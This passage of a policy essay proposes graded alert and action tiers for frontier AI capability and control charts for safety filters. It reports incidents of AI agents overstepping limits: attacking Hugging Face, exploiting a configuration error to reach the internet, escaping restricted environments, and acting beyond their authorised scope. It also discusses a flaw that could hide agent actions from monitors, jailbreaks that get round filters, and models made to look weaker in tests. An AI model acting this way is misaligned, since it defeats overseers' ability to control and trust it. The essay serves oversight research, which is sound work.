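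Later estimates came close to the threshold. Thezvi reports that Anthropic put progress at no less than 1.5 times its earlier pace in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR then estimated 1.9 times as of October, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the increase does not show how much the pace changed in those weeks.

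METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so AI's own contribution would be slightly less than a doubling. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has read the report and Anthropic's policy and thinks the company has already crossed its line. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

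The estimate itself is uncertain. METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement. It also thinks the figure could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones objects that the report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Cotra also wants far more concrete evidence.

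If progress speeds up after a model has passed a lower tier, the developer loses some of the warning time it is already relying on. In the example with tiers at 12 and 40 hours, a 120-day doubling time gave 208 days of warning. If the doubling time fell to 60 days two months after the first crossing, the model would reach 40 hours on day 134. A developer that had planned to finish its safeguards on day 180 would be more than six weeks late, even though its original calculation was correct.

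## Returning to normal after a crossing, and who enforces it

Disinfecting a clean room lowers its colony counts. A worker's past dose stays on record, but the monthly readings fall after the worker moves to other duties, and the annual dose total starts again the next year. In both cases the employer can resume using the same tiers, as the third premise of the argument from precedent requires.

An AI developer can withhold a dangerous model, limit who may use it or put a filter in front of it. These measures don't change what the model can do, so it would score about the same if testers repeated the test without the filter. Deleting the model would lower the developer's best score only for a while, because the developer could train a similar one from the same data and methods. The developer's next model will usually score higher anyway, so after one model has crossed a warning tier, most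 of its successors will cross it too.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a partial exception, and thezvi lists such filtering among Google's safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon. It may work for a narrow subject, such as how to make a particular toxin. It works poorly against hacking, because a model that is good at finding and repairing software faults will also be good at finding faults to exploit.

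Developers therefore respond mainly by changing the safeguards, trying to bring the risk back to where it was even though the reading stays high. Google DeepMind's framework requires filters and similar protections for cyber and weapons risks only when a model goes to outside users. The company may continue to develop such a model and use it internally if it has protected it well enough against theft. This approach makes sense if the danger comes from malicious customers, but it would do little about an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Google DeepMind's levels for stealth and AI research do cover risky internal uses.

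### Moving a tier after a model has crossed it

If a tier stays crossed, the developer has to decide whether to leave the threshold where it is. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company update an alert threshold in response to a crossing if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

The argument for updating thresholds is that it reduces alarm fatigue. If every new model sets off the same alert, testers learn nothing from it and may start to treat the extra work as a formality. A badly placed tier also uses up specialists' time that a more dangerous model may need later. One of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected any threshold fixed now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Another thought that setting limits too early would hold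 back useful work and setting them too late would be useless.

The case against letting the company raise the tier is that it makes the decision when it already has a model it wants to release. It can nearly always find a reason why the old tier was too cautious. If it raises the tier each time, no model will stay above it for long, and the tier will no longer give any warning.

The hacking test from earlier shows when a change is justified. The developer set its tier at 90 tasks, which is the dangerous score of 120 minus three months of growth at 10 tasks a month. A new model then scores 100. The developer has good grounds for a higher tier if one of the numbers in this calculation has changed:

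- If better evidence shows that a model becomes dangerous only at 150 tasks, the tier can move to 120.
- If the developer switches to monthly tests, the tier can move to 110.
- If progress slows to 5 tasks a month, the tier can move to 105.

Suppose instead that nothing has changed and the developer raises the tier to 105 because the alert has become a nuisance. The model that scored 100 no longer triggers the alert. Three months later the next model scores 130, and the developer has had no warning.

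Models later fell below one of Google DeepMind's thresholds, but its cyber alert threshold has stayed crossed since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives that earlier crossing as the reason for extra cyber tests on the model, both with and without a mode that lets it reason for longer. The alert still led to extra work after several models had set it off, which is some evidence that alert fatigue is avoidable.

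Later models fell below Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and other weapons after the company changed its method. In October 2026, the company could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the critical level for biological risks. The old method may have raised the alarm too soon, in which case the new one removed a false alert. Alternatively, the company may have lost about a year of warning. The difference mattered less in practice than it might have, because the company kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

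Regulated industries also move their tiers, but under stricter conditions. A sterile drug maker reviews its alert levels periodically, whether or not a plate has just exceeded one, and inspectors can ask it to justify them. Neither a drug maker nor an employer of radiation workers can raise the upper tier beyond what the regulator or the law allows. An AI company sets both tiers itself and can rewrite the document that contains them. Rijo counts four editions of Google DeepMind's framework in 23 months. Frequent revision is reasonable in a young field, but Google DeepMind publishes no scores for its alert thresholds, so outsiders could not tell if it had moved one.

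The level of acceptable risk can also change. When Google DeepMind judges a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with few protections, the company reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. That is often true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Drug makers are held to a different standard, since one could not justify contamination on its filling line by showing that a competitor's was worse.

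### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in the late summer of 2026. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes the September halt as OpenAI's second pause in three months, after one that followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gives details of the first pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also shelved a release.

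| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| August and September | GPT-6 Astra might have reached, and then did reach, the Critical level for cyber | Delayed parts of the release and added protections |
| September | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Paused training of its most capable models |
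| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved the planned October release |

Only the delay to GPT-6 Astra was a response to a capability tier. It lasted several weeks, according to Rediff, and OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users. Astra's capabilities did not change, and it stayed at the Critical level.

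The other responses followed something a model had done or was inclined to do. A developer has a better chance of restoring the normal state in these cases, which are closer to a contaminated room than to a rise in capability. The developer can repair a faulty configuration, and can retrain a model that oversteps its instructions and then measure whether it oversteps them less often.

OpenAI's restart in October resembled the process simulations that a drug plant runs after a failure. The company told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training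 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said the tests found no easy way out that its monitors would have missed.

That is a narrower claim than saying that no agent can get out, because it allows for routes that are difficult to exploit or that monitors would notice. OpenAI also set its own standard for a successful test, whereas a drug maker normally has to complete at least three clean simulations in a row after a failure. An 11-day pause may have been long enough to fix the flaws the agents had found, but its length is little evidence of how many flaws remained.

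On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

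### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic used to have a rule that required it to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities, and to wait until they were ready. It removed this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

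The argument for the change is that a pause by one company reduces the danger only if others don't quickly build the same thing. If Anthropic stopped and a less careful rival overtook it, the world might end up with equally capable models and weaker safeguards. But frontier companies are usually close together, so the condition for pausing will seldom apply. Anthropic also has to estimate its own lead, which is uncertain, and it has a commercial interest in finding that lead too small to require a pause.

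Anthropic dropped the pledge but still paused some work. In August 2026, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. It decided on these pauses at the time, as OpenAI did with its own. A company may therefore respond well without a prior commitment, but the fourth premise requires the operator to be obliged to respond, so that outsiders can rely on the response even when the company is behind its rivals or short of money.

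### Key risk and key control indicators

Since capability does not return to normal, a developer could try to keep its safeguards normal instead. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, describe a way to link capability to safeguards in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A company first sets a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how often they contain a misbehaving model.

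The thresholds on these indicators come in pairs: if the AI model passes a risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching control threshold to keep the risk within the tolerance. Given any two of the risk threshold, the control threshold and the tolerance, a model of how the harm would happen determines the third. The paper suggests asking experts which hacking task an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The test score would then correspond to an estimated change in real-world risk.

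Suppose a developer will tolerate one serious attack in ten years, or 0.1 a year. It expects 1,000 dangerous requests a year, and a filter blocks most of them. The expected number of attacks is:

dangerous requests × share the filter misses × chance that an answered request leads to an attack

If 1% of answered requests would lead to an attack, the filter may miss up to 1% of requests, because 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 is 0.1. If a better model raises the chance of an attack to 2.5%, the filter may miss only 0.4%, and if the chance rises to 5%, only 0.2%. A filter that always misses 0.4% would therefore be adequate for the first model, just adequate for the second and inadequate for the third.

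The framework requires a developer to pause development if it can't meet the required control threshold. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a company may have to limit the model's abilities instead. They recommend that the company model the risks and set the thresholds before the final training run, which would leave mainly measurement for the period before release. The estimates would still be rough, because nobody knows how many answered requests would lead to an attack, and a tenfold error in that number changes the permitted miss rate tenfold.

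### A control chart for a safety filter

Whether the filter is still working as well as it did last month is an easier question, and a control chart can answer it. The usual type for this purpose is the p-chart, which tracks a proportion. A developer could set one up as follows:

1. It runs the filter on 25 sets of 1,000 dangerous test prompts. The filter misses 100 of the 25,000, an average of 4 per set.
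2. The standard deviation of the number of misses per set is √(1,000 × 0.004 × 0.996), or about 2.
3. The two-sigma warning limit is 4 + 2 × 2, or about 8 misses. The three-sigma control limit is 4 + 3 × 2, or about 10. The lower control limit would be negative, so the chart has none.

The large baseline is important because four misses in a single set could plausibly come from a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 1%.

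From then on, the developer tests a fresh set of 1,000 prompts every week. If the filter misses eight or more, staff run another set the same day and read the prompts that got through. If it misses ten or more, they look for a cause, such as a recent software change, and might restrict access to the model until they find it.

Miss counts are skewed, like colony counts, so false alarms are more common than the normal distribution predicts. A stable filter will miss at least eight prompts in about 5% of sets and at least ten in about 0.8%. Weekly tests would therefore produce two or three false warnings a year and a false alarm at the control limit about once every two and a half years. Two sets in a row would both have at least eight misses by chance in only about one in 390 pairs, so repeating the test immediately is a good way to check a warning.

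If an update doubles the true miss rate to 0.8%, each weekly set has a 55% chance of reaching the warning limit and a 28% chance of reaching the control limit. With the control limit alone, a developer would take three or four weeks on average to detect the change. With 10,000 prompts a week, the filter would normally miss 40 and the control limit would be 59, so a doubling to 80 would almost always be detected in the first test. Automated prompts are cheap enough to run at this scale, so a developer can get the stable baseline and many readings that the first premise requires, neither of which is available for the capability of new models.

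### Attackers, new models and blind spots

The chart can still look normal when the filter no longer gives enough protection. A p-chart's limits are control limits, because they come from the filter's past performance. The miss rate that the developer can tolerate is a specification limit, and as the earlier example shows, it gets stricter as models improve. If the chance that an answered request leads to an attack doubled every four months, it would rise from 1% to 2.5% in just over five months. Soon after that, a filter that still missed 4 prompts in 1,000 would be inadequate, even though it was still within its control limits.

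Attackers also choose their prompts, unlike the microbes in a clean room. If each attempt independently has a 0.4% chance of getting through, somebody who makes 173 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can reduce this risk by closing accounts after repeated suspicious requests. A jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets round the filter, is a more serious problem. It may work nearly every time, while the weekly test still finds only four misses because it doesn't include that wording. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats the coverage of its misuse safeguards separately from their robustness to attack. A p-chart is suited to measuring coverage, but measuring robustness requires people or AI agents to keep looking for new ways to get past the safeguards.

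A developer can also spoil the test by using it to improve the filter. If engineers adjust the filter to block the four prompts that got through and then run the same set again, the count will fall to zero, but the filter may be no better at blocking new requests. Each week's prompts have to be new, but similar enough in difficulty for the counts to be comparable. When the developer changes the model or the filter, it also has to set a new baseline. It could run 25 automated sets in a few days, but it would have to check that the new rate was acceptable before using it as the baseline, or a worse filter's results would count as normal.

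Staff could lower the miss rate simply by making the filter block more of everything. A second chart tracking the harmless prompts that the filter blocks would show this.

Finally, the chart covers only what reaches the safeguard. The vulnerability that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring. A chart of how accurately OpenAI's monitors judged the actions they received would still have looked normal. A drug plant faces the same problem if contamination occurs where nobody has put a sampling plate, so drug makers also test the whole process.

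### Inspectors, dosimetry services and outside audits

In the older fields, the people who check a reading often don't work for the manager who would have to explain it. FDA inspectors compare a drug maker's plate counts with its written limits and can follow up with a warning letter. British employers must use an approved dosimetry service to assess doses and keep records for the workers most exposed to radiation. Companies and workers can still cheat, but these outsiders have the right to see the readings, and the law determines at least part of what happens next.

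AI companies began to publish their tiers voluntarily. Sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve published policies in December 2025. In the blog post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk, a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the latest version of that company's policy but criticises how little it commits to outside checks. The framework allows external parties to take part as needed, but doesn't specify when, or what information they would receive. It also doesn't specify who inside the company can block a release, or what happens if teams disagree. Anthropic has gone further by promising outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

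In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's work at both companies shows what such access can achieve. At OpenAI, the reviewers found faults that the company had to fix, but they did not confirm the repairs. At Anthropic, the company redacted much of the evidence from METR's published report. A drug plant inspector can return to check whether the plant has corrected a fault, and can publish findings without the plant's permission.

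Governments have started to take part, mostly by agreement. Google gave the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon under a voluntary process for testing powerful models before release. El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* reports that Washington had earlier forced Anthropic to briefly suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models. A government can evidently stop a release, but a company can't prepare for such an order unless it knows which test result would lead to one.

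Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They pledged stronger internal controls, monitoring and detection, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The accord also provides for an external auditor. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could continue to ignore its own warning tier after an auditor reported it.

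Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier developers within the US government, similar to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the proposal would evaluate whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are" (thezvi quotes both in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). His objection also applies to most current audits. Campos and colleagues propose that regulators set the risk tolerance, as American aviation regulators do, and that companies be required to stop when their safeguards fall short of it.

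Field and colleagues interviewed researchers who were divided about red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. One at a frontier company thought verifying that companies were keeping to such rules would be "a nightmare". Another pointed out that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger people worry about. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the balance of opinion may not be typical, but both difficulties apply to capability thresholds.

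Safeguards are easier to check from outside. An auditor could run 1,000 new prompts through a company's filter and count how many it fails to block, without having to decide whether the model could help cause a pandemic. Two auditors with similar prompts should get similar counts. The company would still need to give auditors access to the same filter its customers use, and somebody would have to decide in advance what the company must do if, say, 14 prompts got through.

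## A graded AI warning scheme built from the three practices

Factories and clean rooms calculate their tiers from a stable record of past readings, which AI developers don't have for the capability of new models. But the tiers also depend on the operator deciding, before anyone takes a reading, who will investigate a high result, how soon they must report and what happens in the meantime. These decisions involve no statistics, so AI developers can make them too, even though their models' scores keep rising.

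### Practices that do not need a stable process

The practices that transfer are:

- a response that the operator writes before the reading, like a factory's out-of-control action plan
- a named investigator, like a hospital's radiation safety officer
- a deadline for the investigator's report, also from hospital radiation programmes
- a look-back at earlier decisions, which sterile drug makers carry out on batches they filled while a plate was incubating
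- escalation when readings repeatedly pass the lower tier, from factory run rules and clean-room trend reviews
- recorded reasons for any change to a tier, which hospitals need before they raise an investigation level.

Hospitals have combined several of these for decades. The NRC's (1980) model programme for hospitals set two investigational levels for whole-body dose, 1.25 and 3.75 mSv per quarter. The radiation safety officer must report any dose that reaches the lower level to the safety committee at its first meeting after that quarter. After an investigation at the higher level, the committee's minutes go to the hospital's management, and inspectors can read them at their next visit. A hospital may raise the higher level for workers whose jobs require it, but it must document its reasons and the committee must approve them.

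The programme sets no fixed deadline for investigations at the higher level, a weakness that an AI scheme should avoid. The officer only has to investigate "in a timely manner" and report at the first meeting after finishing. An AI developer should set a deadline counted from the day the level is crossed.

The rule can be short. Wichita State University's *The WSU ALARA Program* requires the radiation safety officer to investigate any monthly badge reading above 0.3 mSv from X-rays or gamma rays.

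An AI developer has no batches to recall, so in a look-back it would review the decisions it made after its last test result below the tier, such as which models to release, who should have access to them, and which slower tests to skip because an early score looked low.

Escalation needs a bigger change. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, listed failure to review repeated deviations among the deficiencies its inspectors found in 2016, since repetition can reveal a trend or a corrective action that didn't work. In a factory, two warnings close together are strong evidence of a fault. But when an AI model passes a tier, its successors will usually pass it too, so a second crossing adds little new evidence. A developer should instead escalate when a second model crosses the tier before the developer has finished responding to the first crossing.

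### The three tiers

The scheme below combines these practices. Its deadlines are only illustrative.

| Tier | Trigger | Duty | Person responsible | Closing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Any scheduled test of a new model, released or not | Log the score, its likely error and how hard the testers tried; update the doubling time | Head of testing | The log is complete and the next test has a date |
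| Alert | A score at or above the alert value | Start building safeguards the same day; retest within two weeks; finish the look-back within a month | Named investigator from outside the team that built the model | The safeguards pass their tests, or a retest and a written explanation show that the reading was wrong |
| Action | A score at or above the action value | Stop the model's release, wider internal use and further training; tell the outside auditor within a day; review what the model has already done | Chief executive | The auditor confirms that the safeguards are adequate for this model |

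If a second model reaches the alert value while the first alert is still open, the chief executive must decide in writing whether the next training run may start. If the developer changes a tier, it must publish its reasons before the next test. It may not change a tier while a crossing is still open.

The scheme differs from the older fields mainly in its closing conditions. A clean room can return to normal when its counts fall, but a lower score from the next AI model would not close an alert, because the alert is about how soon a dangerous model may arrive and the developer still needs the safeguards. After an action closes, the developer also needs a new pair of tiers for the next level of danger, because its models will stay above the old tiers. The developer can monitor the safeguards with control charts.

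### Placing the alert tier

In this invented example, a developer sets its action tier at a 50%-success time horizon of 8 hours. It tests its newest model every three months and needs five months to build the safeguards. It can then place the alert tier as follows.

1. Add the testing interval to the building time, which gives eight months. The whole interval counts because a model may pass the alert value the day after a test.
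2. Divide by the doubling time. If time horizons double every four months, eight months is two doublings.
3. Halve the action value once for each doubling. Halving 8 hours twice gives an alert tier of 2 hours.

With a doubling time of 89 days, capability would double about 2.7 times in the same eight months. That would be a 6.7-fold increase, so the alert tier belongs at about 72 minutes.

Choosing between these doubling times is a matter of judgement, but a cautious developer would use the shorter estimate. One researcher at a frontier company, who spoke to Field and colleagues in 2025, assumed four months for their own planning because a trend like that lets people "put it on a calendar".

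The best current models already have time horizons above 8 hours, so a frontier developer would need higher thresholds, but the alert tier would still be 25% or 15% of the action tier.

Delays lower the alert tier further. If testers need two weeks to analyse their results, the tier falls to about 1 hour 50 minutes with the four-month doubling time, or 1 hour 5 minutes with the shorter one. Building safeguards faster raises the tier. A developer that had already designed its safeguards and could finish them in two months would need only five months' warning, so it could set the alert tier at about 3 hours 20 minutes with the four-month doubling time.

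### Three models in six months

Suppose the developer in this invented example tests three successive models, with time horizons of 1.5, 3 and 10 hours.

| Test | Time horizon | With the alert tier at 2 hours | With the alert tier at 72 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.5 hours | Record | Alert, with safeguards due in month 5 |
| Month 3 | 3 hours | Alert, with safeguards due in month 8 | Second alert while the first is open |
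| Month 6 | 10 hours | Action, two months before the safeguards are ready | Action, one month after the safeguards are ready |

With the alert tier at 2 hours, the developer only has to log the result for the 1.5-hour model. The 3-hour model triggers an alert, so staff start building safeguards, repeat the test and review what the developer has released since month 0. They also update the doubling time, because the reading has doubled in three months instead of four. At that pace, a model would reach 8 hours a little over seven months after the first test, about three weeks before the safeguards are due. Two imprecise readings are weak evidence of a faster trend, but staff should still report it to the chief executive.

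The warning has then failed, even if the stop rule works perfectly. The 10-hour model arrives two months too early, and the developer has to keep it from customers and most of its own staff until at least month 8.

With the alert tier at 72 minutes, the 1.5-hour model triggers the work. The 3-hour model arrives while that alert is still open, so the chief executive has to decide whether the next training run can go ahead. By month 6 the safeguards have been ready for a month, but staff have tried them only on models with time horizons of up to 3 hours, so the auditor must check them on the 10-hour model before its release.

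That month of slack could easily disappear. If the 1.5-hour model had scored 70 minutes, which is well within the usual measurement error, it would not have triggered the alert. The safeguards would then have been due in month 8, as with the 2-hour tier. If staff had waited for the month-long look-back before starting to build, the safeguards would not have been ready until month 6.

Under either doubling time, the time horizon should have grown from 3 hours to about 5 or 6 hours in three months, but the new model reached 10 hours. If capability kept growing as fast as it did between the last two tests, the developer would have needed an alert tier of about 19 minutes to get eight months' warning. The developer could not have known this beforehand, and on the earlier trend, a tier that low would have triggered the alert long before 8-hour models were close.

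### METR's template for developers below the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the most capable ones. It lets such a company begin with cheap benchmarks and bring in stricter measures when a model does too well on them. The company can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if all these conditions hold:

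- The model scores below a set of general benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and programming.
- It scores below separate benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The template leaves the threshold scores blank but gives reference scores to help companies choose them. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. The company should set its threshold significantly below both. The reference scores are for models from 2024, so a company adopting the template now would want scores for newer models.

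If a model fails any of the conditions, the stricter measures take effect immediately, and a named person or team must notify the chief executive, the outside auditor and the whole organisation. The company also shares its scores and forecasts with the auditor every three to six months, so a crossing should rarely come as a surprise. These arrangements resemble the record and alert tiers above. METR also wants the company to publish and justify changes to its thresholds, but the template doesn't include looking back at earlier releases or responding separately to repeated alerts.

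After a crossing, the company runs a full evaluation. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security is good enough for the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development until it can. Before scaling up a leading model, it must write a safety case arguing that the next round of training won't pass a dangerous threshold unless the necessary protections are in place. A third party must approve the case.

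That rule could have prevented the failure in the invented example. After the 3-hour model, the developer would have had to argue that the next model would stay below 8 hours. The trend implied 5 or 6 hours, but readings can be wrong by a factor of two, so the true figure might have been 10 or 12 hours. An independent reviewer would have had good reason to make the developer wait.

Radiation protection also takes future doses into account, through dose constraints and the NRC's proposed graded approach, which is based on workers' potential doses. AI developers would similarly benefit from adding a forecast to the alert trigger.

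METR describes its template as a basic example and warns that its stricter measures may be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models. The easy-to-run benchmarks would be of little use to these companies because their models would already have passed them.

### False alarms and their cost

An alert at a time horizon of 72 minutes commits the developer to five months of work on safeguards. If time horizons then double only every seven months, they will take about 19 months to grow from 72 minutes to 8 hours. The safeguards will be ready 14 months before they are needed, and attackers may find ways around them in that time. With the alert tier at 2 hours, the developer would still finish nine months early.

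Radiation protection offers a warning against open-ended caution. In its proposed rule, the NRC complains that employers often kept trying to reduce very low doses without a reasonable stopping point. It also reports that they were generally willing to spend much more to avoid a given dose than the agency thought avoiding it was worth.

Unlike ALARA, an alert has a fixed duty and a closing condition. A developer can also reduce the burden by designing safeguards in advance, as in the 3-hour-20-minute tier above. A retest within two weeks should catch some false readings before the developer has used much of the five months. Finishing a few safeguards early seems worth it to have fewer cases like the 10-hour model, though a small company might disagree.

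*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes detectable increases in capability from intolerable ones. A model might improve the accuracy of somebody's work by 10% without making a serious attack much easier. The paper recommends treating such a result as a reason for more testing and early work on safeguards. It advises against setting thresholds so low that developers have a reason to avoid looking for small effects. If the margin of error around a result includes the intolerable level, testers should enlarge the sample before concluding that the model is below it.

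Some of the researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues worried more about the threshold. One thought AI might soon reach a level people now fear and that this would turn out not to be "that big of a deal". Another wanted rules that could adapt as capabilities changed. Both objections are stronger against a permanent ban than against this scheme, which lets a developer revise a tier if it publishes its reasons and has no threshold crossing still open.

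### Triggers that drift from the real risk

The time horizon in the example comes mostly from software tasks. A model could have a time horizon above 8 hours and be no help to somebody trying to grow a virus, while a model that is worse at programming but trained on biological data could be dangerous at 1 hour. The METR template partly deals with this by using several benchmarks and including a separate question about special training.

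One researcher told Field and colleagues that concrete red lines drift from the real danger, and saw this as an inherent struggle. But another interviewee pointed out that a vague ban on self-improvement might cover even ordinary tools such as compiler optimisation, which makes a program run faster. Some interviewees also thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

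A former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The description is fair, because a numeric limit can't identify an unusual danger, but a manager can't change a reading by arguing. The scheme therefore starts an investigation when a score passes the limit, and the investigator judges the danger. The investigator can conclude that a high score is harmless for a particular threat, but can't cancel the investigation or skip the written explanation.

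Publishing two numbers would make the uncertainty clearer. METR asks frontier companies for an early-warning score, below which they are confident that a model isn't dangerous, and a best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. If these were 30% and 70% on some test, a model at 50% would need closer study. A company that was unsure what the test measured would have to leave a wider gap between the two scores.

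Five of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. The record tier provides some of this information even if the alert and action values are badly chosen. But it has to cover unreleased models, because 17 of the researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

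*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* likewise advises combining several kinds of evidence and aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". It also says that not every threshold crossing should halt development. In this scheme, only crossing into the action tier does, so the developer needs much better evidence for where that tier begins than for where the alert tier begins.

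### Training up to the line

If a result below 2 hours triggers no response, a developer may aim for 1 hour 55 minutes. Critics of the NRC's plan to drop ALARA see a similar risk with radiation doses.

AI companies want more capable models, so few are likely to stay just below an alert tier for long. They have more reason to make a capable model look weaker in tests. For example, testers might give it poor tools, or the company might train it to refuse the test questions. The METR template requires testers to try as hard as a malicious user with full access to the model would, including by training it further on harmful tasks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says some thresholds should be set without counting a model's safeguards, because users can bypass or remove them.

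A company could also divide abilities among several models, each below the alert value. The hospital programme from 1980 advised against a similar practice with radiation, which was to keep individual doses low by exposing more people, if that significantly raised the total dose. Similarly, an AI developer would test models together when customers are likely to combine them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a finding that a group of open-source models outperformed single models with extra training on various tasks.

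The paper warns that a company can also creep towards a limit by judging each model only by how much riskier it is than the last. If the company accepts any release whose time horizon is up to 40% longer than its predecessor's, five releases can take the time horizon from 1.5 hours to 8. Fixed tiers prevent this, provided the company doesn't move them after every release.

If a company does train its models right up to a limit, a margin of safety reduces the harm. The paper suggests acting when a model adds substantially to a risk, before the risk becomes severe. For models that anyone can download and modify, it suggests a threshold perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw these models after release.

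Companies also need to be confident that an honest high reading won't automatically count against them. The NRC's first proposal for its hospital programme used the term "Action Level", which some people took for a lower dose limit. The NRC renamed the tiers "Investigational Levels" and said that inspectors would check whether the hospital had carried out the review, not whether a dose had exceeded the level. An AI auditor could treat the alert tier the same way, so that building a 3-hour model wouldn't break the rules but failing to investigate it would.

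The action tier has to be stricter, and a company that sets its own limit has an obvious reason to set it high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or deployment when it crossed one. Enforcing the halt would be harder, because somebody would have to make the company in the example withhold its 10-hour model for two months while its competitors released theirs.
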